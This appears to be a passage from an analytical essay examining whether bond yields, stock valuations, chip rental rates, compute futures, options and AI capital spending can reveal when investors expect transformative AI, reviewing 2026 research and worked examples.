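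In the abstract, Maresca describes the effect on yields as "negative and muted for all maturities", even when people adopt AI very quickly. But a total fall of about one percentage point in the ten-year real yield over three years does not look muted. Either something else caused part of that fall, or adding up the yield changes across the windows overstates AI's effect.

### More saving by the rich

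Rich households save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI makes the owners of capital richer, total saving rises and interest rates fall even if nobody becomes poorer. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, gives this idea a formal model. In it the long-run interest rate is

R = ρ / (1 + θW),

where ρ is impatience, W is the wealth of capital owners and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. With ρ at 4% and θW at 0.25, the rate is 3.2%. If their wealth doubles, the rate falls to about 2.7%.

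Andrews and Farboodi cite the January version of Caballero's paper as a possible explanation for their results. The explanation is appealing because it doesn't require pessimism about growth. But in the July 2026 version, Caballero distinguishes the interest rate during the boom from the rate afterward. During the boom, the rate rises because companies invest heavily and need to attract savings. It falls only after enough AI capital is in place, and only if the optimism lasts long enough for companies to build it.

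If investors believed this story, good news about AI should have raised real rates for the next few years and lowered them for the distant future. Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell at all maturities around good-news releases, and fell most at short maturities. Caballero's July model better describes the level of rates, which has risen while companies invest.

That borrowing is now large. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quotes an investor who put AI-related spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, heading for nearly $1 trillion in 2027, and attributes part of the year's rise in Treasury yields to the resulting bond sales. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how companies' long-term bonds compete with Treasuries for the same buyers. If investors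 expect companies to borrow more after a new model is released, yields should rise around the release. In the event studies of closed models, yields fell, so the effect of expected borrowing must either appear on other days or be weaker than whatever pushes yields down.

### Safer government debt

The explanations so far treat US government bonds as certain to pay. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in their thetwocents post that Treasuries are risky and that AI could make them safer. *America's Risky Debt* (Lustig 2026) develops the premise that Treasuries are risky, arguing that investors now pay less for their supposed safety and sell them on bad news about the budget.

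Kung and colleagues start from the effect of growth on the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for ten years, revenue would be $572 billion lower, but mandatory spending would be only $43 billion lower. Taxes rise with incomes, while most spending depends on how many people are old or on what Congress decides. Faster growth therefore leaves the government with more money to repay its debts. Kung and colleagues project the budget over 30 years and, like the CBO, assume that real interest rates rise with growth.

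| Extra productivity growth per year | Gain in the value of US debt | Debt in 2055, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 172 |
| 0.1 points | $1.3 trillion | – |
| 0.5 points | $6.5 trillion | 124 |

The debt was worth about $32 trillion, so an extra 0.1 points of growth would make it about 4% more valuable. If investors fully priced in that growth, nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points, although elsewhere the post gives 101 for the same scenario. Across 17 model releases, the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in three days. At 70 basis points per 0.1 points of growth, that requires only about 0.01 points of extra growth per release, or roughly 0.3 points over 30 releases. Such a modest boost from AI is much easier to believe than a loss of 1.47 points.

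This conversion may greatly overstate how much growth lowers yields, however. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that ten-year yields rose by about 3 basis points for each extra point of projected debt relative to GDP. By the CBO's figures, 0.1 points of extra growth would cut the debt ratio after ten years by about two points, counting both the smaller debt and the larger economy. That would lower yields by about 6 basis points instead of 70. Each release would then have to add about 0.1 points to expected growth, and 30 releases would add 3 points, which is as hard to believe as the losses implied by the simplest model.

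The fiscal explanation also doesn't fully explain the fall in TIPS yields. Kung and colleagues split the effect of better public finances into lower expected inflation, a smaller term premium and a higher convenience yield, which is what investors pay to hold something as safe and easy to sell as a Treasury. Lower expected inflation doesn't reduce TIPS yields. A smaller term premium could, and may account for the part of the fall that came from premia. None of the three changes the real short rate that investors expect, so the explanation can't account for the fall of 23 to 35 basis points in r*.

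Default insurance on US government debt gives a more direct check, because its price should fall if Treasuries become safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of five-year insurance around releases. If only the government became safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen after good news. The gap instead narrowed slightly, though not significantly, and corporate yields also fell. Neither check is decisive. Investors may expect a government in trouble to let inflation rise instead of defaulting, which would not trigger the insurance. AI news may have made some companies safer too.

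Kung and colleagues acknowledge that politics also weakens this explanation. When growth produced budget surpluses in the late 1990s, Congress used much of the money for tax cuts in 2001 and 2003. Investors who remember this would not count on the government to save an AI windfall.

### Why bad news did not raise yields

If news of faster progress lowers yields, news of slower progress should raise them, whichever explanation is right. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell clearly after good news and barely moved after bad news, which none of the models predicts.

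They suggest that the releases counted as bad news may not have been bad news overall, because the forecast they used concerns only the date of one particular kind of AI. Another Metaculus forecast gives the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 1.3 points around the 17 good-news releases and 0.5 points around the 13 bad-news releases. If investors cared about how capable AI would eventually become, they would have had some good news nearly every time. But nearly all of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, after which the probability had little room left to rise, so the idea is untested for later releases, which make up most of the sample.

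A simpler possibility is that yields fell by chance. Thirteen releases are too few to rule out that yields tend to rise moderately after bad news. Across 2022–23, 2024 and 2025, yields rose around bad-news releases in some periods and fell in others.

### Reading timelines when the sign is unknown

Event studies measure changes in investors' beliefs, so they can't show how likely investors think transformative AI is. They matter for AI timelines because they test the assumption that yields rise when investors come to expect transformative AI sooner. Yields fell around the releases of closed models. The explanations that fit best are that bondholders don't share in the gains from AI, or that frightened workers save more. Either would keep yields low even if investors expected transformative AI soon.

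This weakens the inference from low yields more than the inference from high ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that investors expect transformative AI soon. If investors don't expect it, yields are low 60% of the time. If they expect it and the Ramsey rule is right, yields are low only 5% of the time. If they expect it but AI has little net effect on yields, yields are again low 60% of the time. The table shows what the reader should believe after seeing yields, depending on how much they trust the Ramsey rule. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

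| Confidence in the Ramsey rule | Chance that investors expect AI soon, if yields are low | Chance that investors expect AI soon, if yields are high |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 37% |
| 80% | 6% | 34% |
| 50% | 12% | 30% |

A reader who is certain of the Ramsey rule can nearly rule out short timelines when yields are low, as Chow and colleagues did in 2023 for the timelines they thought investors held. If the reader gives the rule even a 20% chance of failing, the probability left on short timelines triples. High yields are not strong evidence of short timelines even if the rule holds, so doubting it weakens that evidence only slightly.

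In every model where AI lowers yields, people survive and still want their money. If investors widely expected AI to kill everyone, no shareholders would expect to get rich from it, no one would have reason to save as a precaution, and a bond would be worth less to every investor. Low yields are therefore better evidence that investors do not expect extinction than that they do not expect an economic boom.

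## What equity valuations can and cannot reveal

To gauge how investors feel about AI, most people look at share prices before bond yields. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their 2023 post, that trying to extract a timeline from share prices is futile. One of their reasons is that news of faster growth can push share prices either up or down.

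### Growth and the discount rate

A share is a claim on all the dividends a company will ever pay. If dividends grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, then

price / dividend = 1 / (r − g).

Faster growth increases future dividends, which raises stock prices. But under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, it also raises the return investors require, which lowers prices. The table shows the price-dividend ratio when dividends grow as fast as the economy and impatience, ρ, is 2%.

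| σ | 1% growth | 3% growth | 3% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 20 | 17 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| 2 | 67 | 200 | 67 |

If σ is below 1, people are reluctant to shift consumption over time, so the required return rises by more than growth does and share prices fall. If σ is above 1, share prices rise. Economists have not settled whether σ is above or below 1. Chow and colleagues note that papers on the whole economy often put it below 1 and papers on asset prices typically put it above 1, while a study of mortgage borrowers estimated 0.1. Both versions of their argument include a sentence that reverses the relationship between σ and share prices, but share prices fall in their example with σ at 0.1, which agrees with the table.

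The formula also fails at the growth rates that matter most. With σ at 2, permanent growth of 4% would make share prices infinite, so the formula can't price an economy that grows at 30% forever. If the rapid growth eventually ends, share prices depend on how long it lasts.

Extinction risk always lowers the ratio, because extinction would make shares worthless. In the bottom row, the ratio is 67 both in an economy growing at 1% and in one growing at 3% with a 1% yearly chance of extinction, so nobody could distinguish the two using share prices. The real interest rate would be 2.5% in the first economy and 4.5% in the second, which is why Chow and colleagues prefer bonds.

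Some readers of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* proposed comparing AI companies with the rest of the market, since the same discount rate applies to both. One reader made this case for chipmakers in the comments at the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose σ is 0.5 and growth rises from 1% to 3%. The market's ratio falls from 33 to 20, but a company whose dividends grow at 5% would have a ratio of 33. The comparison removes the discount rate, but it shows only how well investors expect some companies to do relative to others. AI companies' shares would also gain if they took customers from other companies while the economy grew at its usual pace.

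### Paying for a hedge

AI shares could also be expensive because investors buy them as insurance against AI, as in Chen's model. Each year in the model there is some chance of a singularity, a sudden jump in AI productivity. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

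At the model's level of risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after its loss. AI shares pay the most at that point, so the household will pay a lot for them beforehand. The table shows the resulting price-dividend ratios.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, if 20% of singularities cause extinction | Other shares, if 20% of singularities cause extinction |
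|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies. If it could, it would insure itself fully, and most of the premium on listed AI shares would disappear. The risk of extinction also shrinks the premium, because AI shares are useless as insurance if nobody survives to collect.

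The valuations of AI shares are not enough to determine the probability of a singularity, because the model's answer also depends on how much the household expects to lose. If AI shares have a valuation ratio 1.4 times that of other shares, the table implies a 0.5% yearly chance of a singularity, assuming the household's consumption would fall by 25%. If it would fall by 40%, the model's equations imply a yearly chance of only about 0.2%. The gap could also come from ordinary optimism about dividend growth, which raises any company's ratio. Chen points out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but accepts that part of this reflects faster growth in earnings.

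The model's price-dividend ratios of 10 to 13 are also far below the actual ratio for the S&P 500. The index pays dividends of well under 2% of its price, so its ratio is above 50. Chen warns that one result, on whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, though the ratios do not depend on it. The flat share prices around AI releases also count against the model.

### Who keeps the gains

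A technology can transform the economy without enriching the shareholders of the companies that build it. Chow and colleagues mention that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits, a limit it has since dropped, and that a government might nationalise a company that developed transformative AI. The company that profits most may also be one whose shares the public can't buy. Ford, founded in 1903, did not sell shares to the public until 1956, long after its cars had changed American life.

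The railway boom of the 1840s shows that investors can be right about a technology and still lose money. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, while the number of passengers roughly doubled. Companies had built too many competing lines at too high a cost. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes from this episode that infrastructure can be valuable to society even when its investors overpay.

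Internet investors made a similar mistake. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak. Cisco, which made much of the internet's equipment and was briefly the world's most valuable company, did not regain its 2000 share price until December 2025. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value but was worth $2.3 trillion by March 2026, according to *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026). In the same month, Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth $3.7 trillion and Meta $1.65 trillion. In 2000 Google was still private and Meta did not exist, so even an investor who foresaw the internet's importance could not have bought shares in either.

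Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, asks how much of AI's value its developers can keep, which economists call value capture. The gains often go to whoever controls the other things needed to sell a product, such as factories, distribution or customer relationships. For example, GPT-5 proposed experiments that cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40%. The biotechnology company Ginkgo ran the experiments and sells the resulting product, and neither Ginkgo nor OpenAI has disclosed whether OpenAI receives any of the revenue. The robot maker Figure decided to develop its own AI instead of relying on OpenAI.

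Distributors and customers also capture some of the value AI creates. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which kept about 16% of those sales as fees. On Vercel, which gives software developers access to many AI models, the amount of text OpenAI's models processed nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of that usage at published prices rose only about 15%. If competition keeps prices low, most of the benefit of transformative AI could go to its users, and AI companies' share prices would understate its arrival.

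### The record of valuation ratios

Records of whole-market valuations go back far enough to test whether high share prices have predicted high profits. A company's price-earnings ratio is its share price divided by its yearly profit per share. Because profits fall sharply in recessions, John Campbell and Robert Shiller instead divided the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. This measure is called the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE.

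Campbell and Shiller (1988), in *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends*, found that share prices alone were not the best available forecast of future dividends in US data from 1871 to 1986, because past profits improved the forecast. Their best forecast of the value of future dividends gave between two-thirds and three-quarters of the weight to average past profits and the rest to the current price.

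A high valuation ratio can return to normal because profits catch up with the price or because the price falls. Only the first would make the ratio a good forecast of an economic boom. In *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*, Campbell and Shiller tested both using US data up to 2000 and data from twelve countries since 1970. They found that valuation ratios were poor at forecasting growth in dividends, profits or productivity, and were mainly useful for forecasting share prices. *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends* (Alpha Architect, 2014), which summarises their research, reports that the dividend-price ratio explained 0.25% of the variation in later dividend growth and 63% of the variation in later real price changes. Because high valuations have historically been followed by poor returns rather than faster growth, it is hard to infer AI's effect on productivity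 from the stock market.

Even at forecasting returns, the ratios have had a mixed record since the 1990s. The table shows what happened after three warnings based on CAPE. The price changes are adjusted for inflation but exclude dividends.

| Date of the ratio | CAPE | Change in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 28 | +46% over ten years |
| January 2001 | 37 | −24% over ten years |
| January 2018 | above 32 | about +90% by the end of 2025 |

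The first two warnings came from Campbell and Shiller. CXO Advisory's *Is Irrational Exuberance Over Yet?* quotes their 2001 view that the ratios made "a stronger case for a poor stock market outlook" than ever before. They also admitted that ratios so far outside their historical range challenged their own theory. The third warning came from Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018), which compared a CAPE above 32 with a long-term norm of 16.6 and noted that it had been that high only in 1929 and during the internet boom. That forecast has a year left, but prices would have to fall by almost half for it to come true.

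Since 1992 CAPE has been below 16.6 only for some months during the financial crisis, so an investor who waited for it to return to normal would have missed most of three decades of gains. Changes in how companies report profits may explain part of why CAPE has stayed high. *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* replaced reported profits with after-tax corporate profits from the national accounts, which made the forecasts of stock returns more accurate and also higher. In *Are Stocks Too High?*, Shiller (2018) describes CAPE's critics as mainly looking for reasons why the observed ratio is too high.

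### What today's prices require

At the end of 2025, the CAPE of the US market was about 40, a level it had exceeded only around the peak of the internet boom. The largest AI-related companies have grown faster than the market. Sarkar and Wells list twelve of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC, with a combined value of about $25 trillion in March 2026. Private investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion that month and Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

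Peterson calculated what revenue would justify the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The calculation assumes that revenue grows at a constant rate for ten years from its 2026 level, while cash flow rises from −10% of revenue to a mature margin. After that, both grow by 2% a year. Peterson then solved for the ten-year growth rate at which the discounted cash flows add up to the valuation. The table shows the results alongside simpler calculations for the US market and Nvidia.

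| Valuation | Assumptions | Growth needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| US market, CAPE of 40 | 5% real return, 1.2% a year from dividends, CAPE stays at 40 | Real profits +3.8% a year |
| US market, CAPE of 40 | As above, but CAPE falls to 25 | Real profits +8.8% a year |
| Nvidia, $4.49 trillion | 10% return, no dividends, 50% profit margin, price falls to 20 times profits | Revenue +14% a year |
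| OpenAI, $852 billion | 10% discount rate, 40% margin | Revenue +31% a year |
| OpenAI, $852 billion | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | Revenue +49% a year |
| Anthropic, $965 billion | 10% discount rate, 40% margin | Revenue +23% a year |
| Anthropic, $965 billion | 15% discount rate, 25% margin | Revenue +41% a year |

US companies' real profits per share have grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so the market needs a decade of unusually fast profit growth even if valuations stay high. Nvidia's requirement looks modest because the calculation starts from revenue that is already large, four times the $81.6 billion in sales it made in the quarter that ended in April 2026.

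OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow much more. Their combined revenue in ten years would have to be $2.79 trillion under the harsher assumptions and $733 billion under the more favorable ones. If the world were spending $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by then, the two companies would need 56% of it in the first case and 15% in the second. Neither assumed margin is close to recent results. In 2025 Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of about $4.6 billion.

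By October 2026, investors were discussing prices of about $1.4 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic. At those prices, the combined requirement would be $5.4 trillion or $1.4 trillion.

These figures are very large for two companies but small compared with the economic effect of transformative AI. Revenue of $2.79 trillion is a little over 2% of what the world now produces in a year. Two very successful companies could reach it even if the world economy grew at its usual pace.

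If investors did expect 30% growth, the profits would be believable, but a 15% discount rate would be far too low, since the Ramsey rule implies a real rate of about 31% when σ is 1. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth 25 cents today at 15% but only 7 cents at 31%.

### Testing for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future payments can't justify. Investors may pay it because they expect to sell to someone else for more. In symbols,

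price = fundamental value + bubble.

Nobody can observe a share's fundamental value, so any test for a bubble is also a test of the model used to estimate that value. This is the joint hypothesis problem. An AI share may look too expensive only because the model omits some source of future profit.

Wang and Chen respond by proposing five kinds of evidence: how exposed a company is to AI, whether its cash flows can support its price, whether the price is rising explosively, how much hype and new share issuance surround it, and whether its spending on infrastructure can pay for itself. Their paper reviews existing research and sets out a research design but reports no new estimates. They judge AI to be a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They worry most about private developers of AI models, software companies with thin profits and speculative data centres.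 They consider the leading chipmakers' valuations better supported because those companies already earn large profits.

Sarkar and Wells ran a statistical test on share prices from 2018 to 2026. In simplified form, it estimates δ in

today's price = δ × yesterday's price + random change.

An ordinary share price has a δ of about 1, so a rise yesterday doesn't make a rise today more likely. If δ is above 1, each rise tends to lead to further rises and the price grows explosively. Older versions of the test wrongly classify volatile periods as bubbles and flag almost every AI-related share. Sarkar and Wells adjusted for volatility and found explosive growth still under way in Alphabet, TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron. They found none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, although the same method dates the internet bubble from April 1995 to September 2000.

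The evidence for individual companies is weaker than the bubble dates suggest. The test uses a 10% threshold, so about one of the twelve companies should trigger it by chance, and six did. When Sarkar and Wells estimated δ for each company since 2022, only Micron's estimate exceeded 1 by more than its margin of error. They also give two date ranges for Nvidia's bubble, January to August 2024 and November 2023 to September 2024.

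The test uses only prices, so it can't tell whether explosive profits justify explosive prices. That may be why it flags chipmakers, which Wang and Chen consider among the better-supported companies. Anyone who sold Nvidia because of the test would have missed further gains. Its share price rose to about $147 in November 2024, two months after the later date for the end of its bubble, and the company was worth far more by March 2026.

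### Dating the arrival of AI

None of these measures can show when transformative AI will arrive. Unlike a bond, a share has no maturity date, and its price combines profits from every future year. At a 10% discount rate, profits that begin in 20 years support the same price as profits that begin in ten years, provided they are 2.6 times as large. A high price for an AI company could therefore reflect either moderate success soon or enormous success much later. About three-quarters of the value in Peterson's harsher scenario comes from after the tenth year, and what happens in those years is an assumption of the calculation.

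The timing of a boom is also a poor guide to when a technology will transform the economy. Wang and Chen describe a theory by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which the shares of innovative companies rise while investors are still learning how productive a new technology is, then fall as the risk spreads to the whole economy. Prices can follow this pattern even if investors are rational, and the peak reflects how uncertain investors are, not how close the transformation is. Sarkar and Wells's test dates the end of the internet bubble to September 2000, when only about half of American adults were online.

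## What compute prices and AI investment can reveal

Many contracts for computing power end on a fixed date, unlike shares. AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Many rent chips from cloud companies at an hourly rate. Customers who want certainty can sign a long-term capacity contract, which reserves a block of chips for months or years. Data-centre owners sign power contracts, some lasting decades. Investors can buy chipmakers' shares, or options on those shares, whose value depends on the share price on or before a fixed date.

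These contracts could carry information about the arrival of transformative AI, even though none pays out when it happens, because anyone who expects chips to do much more valuable work should pay more for them.

### What sets the rental rate

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the market rate for renting Nvidia's H100 chip at $2.40 an hour. An owner whose own projects earn less than that would do better to rent the chip out. The rate therefore measures the value of the least useful hour of chip time that owners keep for themselves, and their best projects may be worth far more.

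The rate also depends on how many chips exist and how good the newer ones are. Suppose a market has 100 chips, and customers spend a fixed total of $300 an hour.

| What happens | Customers' spending per hour | Chips | Rate per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300 | 100 | $3.00 |
| AI becomes more useful | $450 | 100 | $4.50 |
| A shortage removes a third of the chips | $300 | 67 | $4.50 |
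| AI becomes more useful, and 50 new chips arrive that each do three times the work | $450 | 100 old, 50 new | $1.80 (old chip) |

The rental rate rises by half in both the second and third rows, but only the second row shows good news about AI. Total spending distinguishes the two cases, so a rental rate means little without the number of chips. In the last row, customers value AI as highly as in the second, but the old chip rents for 40% less than at the start.

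Transformative AI would push chip rental rates up sharply only if chips stayed scarce. Suppose an office worker produces $175,000 a year, and one H100 running day and night could do the same work. Customers would pay up to $20 an hour to rent it. If the work took ten chips, they would pay at most $2 an hour for each, and would have no reason to pay more than today's rate.

### Rental rates since 2023

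The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, explains in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that companies set most compute prices in private deals, so even past prices are hard to find. It cites Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which estimates that the chips installed by the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

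Advertised rates show only roughly how the price of compute has changed. In 2023, when the H100 was new and scarce, some providers asked as much as $8 an hour for it. By late 2024, some charged about $2. *Puro-2B* (2026), a project to train a small language model cheaply, used $3.25 as its reference rate for July 2026. *AquiLLM* (2026) lists rates from providers' own pages in September 2026, with specialist clouds at about $2 to $3.50 and Microsoft and Amazon at about $7. That difference between sellers is larger than any clear change in rates since late 2024, while the largest technology companies more than tripled their yearly investment over the same period.

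The price of what the chips produce has fallen much further. Companies sell language model output by the token, a fragment of a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) adjusts for model quality and finds that its price index fell during 2025 in a few steps as new models appeared, while the prices of models already on sale barely moved. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, although this estimate is imprecise.

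A shortage of chips may explain the pause. A shortage can also leave prices unchanged. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* describes how AI companies that sold flat subscriptions used to respond to shortages by limiting usage or making customers wait. Many have only recently begun charging for use. Anthropic, for example, began moving business customers to a fee per token in April 2026, citing the shortage of computing power.

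### Futures on chip rental

As of December 2026, none of the futures exchanges that announced chip-rental contracts this year has started trading them, so there are no volumes to report.

| Exchange | Source of the price index | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | May 2026 | Planned for 5 October 2026, now early 2027 at the soonest |
| Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) | Ornn | 19 May 2026 | Needs approval |
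| Architect | – | 28 May 2026 | Seeking approval in November |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | 3 September 2026 | Seeking approval in November |

Willkie's *Great Question, Let's Break It Down* (2026) gives the dates for ICE and Architect, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives the date for Nodal. Nodal and Architect were still waiting on 18 November (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*). The prediction market Kalshi may be ahead of them. CME's chief executive complained in August that Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

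CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes the most detailed plan, with one contract for the H100 and one for the newer B200. Each contract would cover 730 hours, or a month's use of one chip. At $3 an hour, a contract would be worth $2,190. Buyers and sellers would settle in cash, and monthly contracts would run up to 36 months ahead.

金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年* (2026) reports that the CFTC extended its review in September and that CME agreed on 4 November to wait at least another 60 days. CME's condition was that no rival could list a similar contract in the meantime. The regulator's main worry is that a few large suppliers could move the index. Silicon Data collects prices from cloud companies and private rental markets, while Ornn counts only completed trades. Andrawes Bahou, the chief executive of Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that someone would probably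 manipulate an index of short-term rentals, because few trades feed into it and moving it would cost little. Compute Desk sells a competing index, so Bahou has an interest in the argument. The trading firm DRW also has an interest, since it backs Silicon Data (CME Group, 2026) and plans to trade contracts based on its index.

### Why today's rate says little about next year's

Storage ties today's oil price to next year's, but nobody can store computing time. Next year's rate for a chip can be double or half today's without giving anyone a riskless profit, so news about next year's demand will not affect today's rate as it does with oil. A forecast that the rate will stay the same is therefore less reliable for chips than for oil, and futures prices have more room to improve on it.

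Electricity is the closest comparison to computing power, since it is also expensive to store. Its forward prices include premia that make them biased forecasts of later spot prices. In a 2002 model by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon, forward prices are too low when buyers expect weak and steady demand, but too high when demand looks strong or volatile, because buyers will pay to avoid a price spike. Francis Longstaff and Ashley Wang later found significant premia even in prices for next-day electricity in the eastern United States. If chip rental prices behave the same way, futures would overstate future rates during a shortage, when readers would be most tempted to interpret them as news about AI.

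Futures would still have one advantage over bonds. Suppose an H100 will rent for $3 in three years without transformative AI and for $20 with it. A 10% chance of transformative AI would raise the futures price to

0.9 × $3 + 0.1 × $20 = $4.70,

or 57% above $3. If money were worth half as much in the AI case, the price would be about $3.90, which is still easy to notice. In the earlier bond example, a 20% chance of 30% growth added only 0.74 points to a 30-year yield. But the example needs chips to stay scarce, and the contracts would show nothing beyond 36 months.

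Long-term capacity contracts cover a longer period but are harder to interpret. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats them as claims on something that nobody can store, that loses value as better chips arrive, and that comes from sellers who may go bankrupt. A low price could reflect any of these, or low expectations for AI.

Power contracts run longest, but high electricity prices mostly reflect buyers' desire to get power sooner. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour loses $1,752 in rent if it sits idle for a month. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of power costs about $1,230. An owner could pay double for electricity all year and still gain by connecting a month sooner. This calculation doesn't depend on expectations about AI beyond the next year or so.

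### Options on a chipmaker's shares

Option prices imply probabilities for a range of share prices, not just a single expected value. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, by a certain date. Suppose a chipmaker's shares cost $200. An investor buys a three-year call with a strike of $595 and sells one with a strike of $605. Together they pay $10 if the shares end above $605 and nothing if they end below $595. If the pair costs $1, then, ignoring interest, the risk-neutral probability that the shares will at least triple is about 10%. Repeating this at every strike gives a full risk-neutral distribution of the share price.

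The distribution stops about three years ahead, where listed options on large American companies usually end. It also describes the chipmaker's prospects, which can differ from AI's, for example if more customers design their own chips, as Amazon and Alphabet do.

Suppose the shares would have a 50% chance of tripling if transformative AI arrived within three years. If they would have a 5% chance of tripling without it, the 10% overall chance implied by option prices would mean an 11% chance of arrival. If they would have an 8% chance without it, the implied chance of arrival would be 5%, and at 10% it would be zero. The chance of tripling without transformative AI can't be determined from option prices, and the correction for risk adds another unknown.

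### What the spending implies

Companies' investment plans are another possible source of forecasts. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asked how productive AI would have to become to justify what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are spending. Together the five invested $155 billion in 2022, $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts and analysts' figures put 2026 at $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, though no company has given formal guidance for that year.

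The calculation assumes that companies invest until one more data centre would only just break even, and that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. The $155 billion invested in 2022 was therefore just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. In the model, the stock that companies want rises in proportion to AI's productivity, so if productivity becomes 2.69 times as high, they want about $1,670 billion. They then need about $1,050 billion of extra equipment, plus $155 billion to replace what wears out in the first year and about $417 billion in each of the next three. The sum is roughly $2.45 trillion, which matches the total for 2024 to 2027.

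On this reasoning, managers believe that AI has become, or soon will become, about 2.7 times as productive. That alone would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and a 50% chance of another in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
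| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The investment data support only the first row. The other rows depend on two 50% probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose because 50% represents the greatest uncertainty. Even in the "singularity," growth averages only about 7% a year over seven years, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues require for transformative AI.

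For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter turned to share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06%. Subtracting that from a required real return of about 8% leaves dividend growth of 7% a year, which the model produces if a jump has a 4% chance of occurring each year. This step is weaker because it treats the growth implied by the whole market as growth in the AI sector, and because high valuations have more often been followed by poor returns than by fast growth. Companies also return a lot of money by buying back shares, so total payouts should grow more slowly than dividends per share.

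In the model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point at a risk aversion of 3, even when the AI sector makes up the whole economy. Uncertainty about when jumps will come makes people save more, which limits the rise. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three points. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make government debt safer, which could offset another 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields. If they are right, bond yields could barely move even if investors expected a very large AI boom.

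The same spending also fits very different beliefs. In the model, companies build more when they see a chance of a jump next year, even if nothing has happened yet. Its equations give the same desired stock of equipment for any of these beliefs:

- AI is already 2.7 times as productive.
- There is a 50% chance that AI will be about 4.9 times as productive next year.
- There is a 10% chance that it will be about 33 times as productive next year.

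Spending totals can't distinguish the first belief, which is compatible with no transformative AI at all, from the last, which is close to a short AI timeline.

### Five companies' bet

Anyone who thinks oil futures are too high can push the price down by selling them, but there is no such direct way to bet against Microsoft's spending on data centres. A few executives set the investment figures, and critics influence them only indirectly, by selling shares or charging more for loans. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* accordingly describes the spending as a good measure of what AI companies believe, but notes that the growth estimates need many assumptions.

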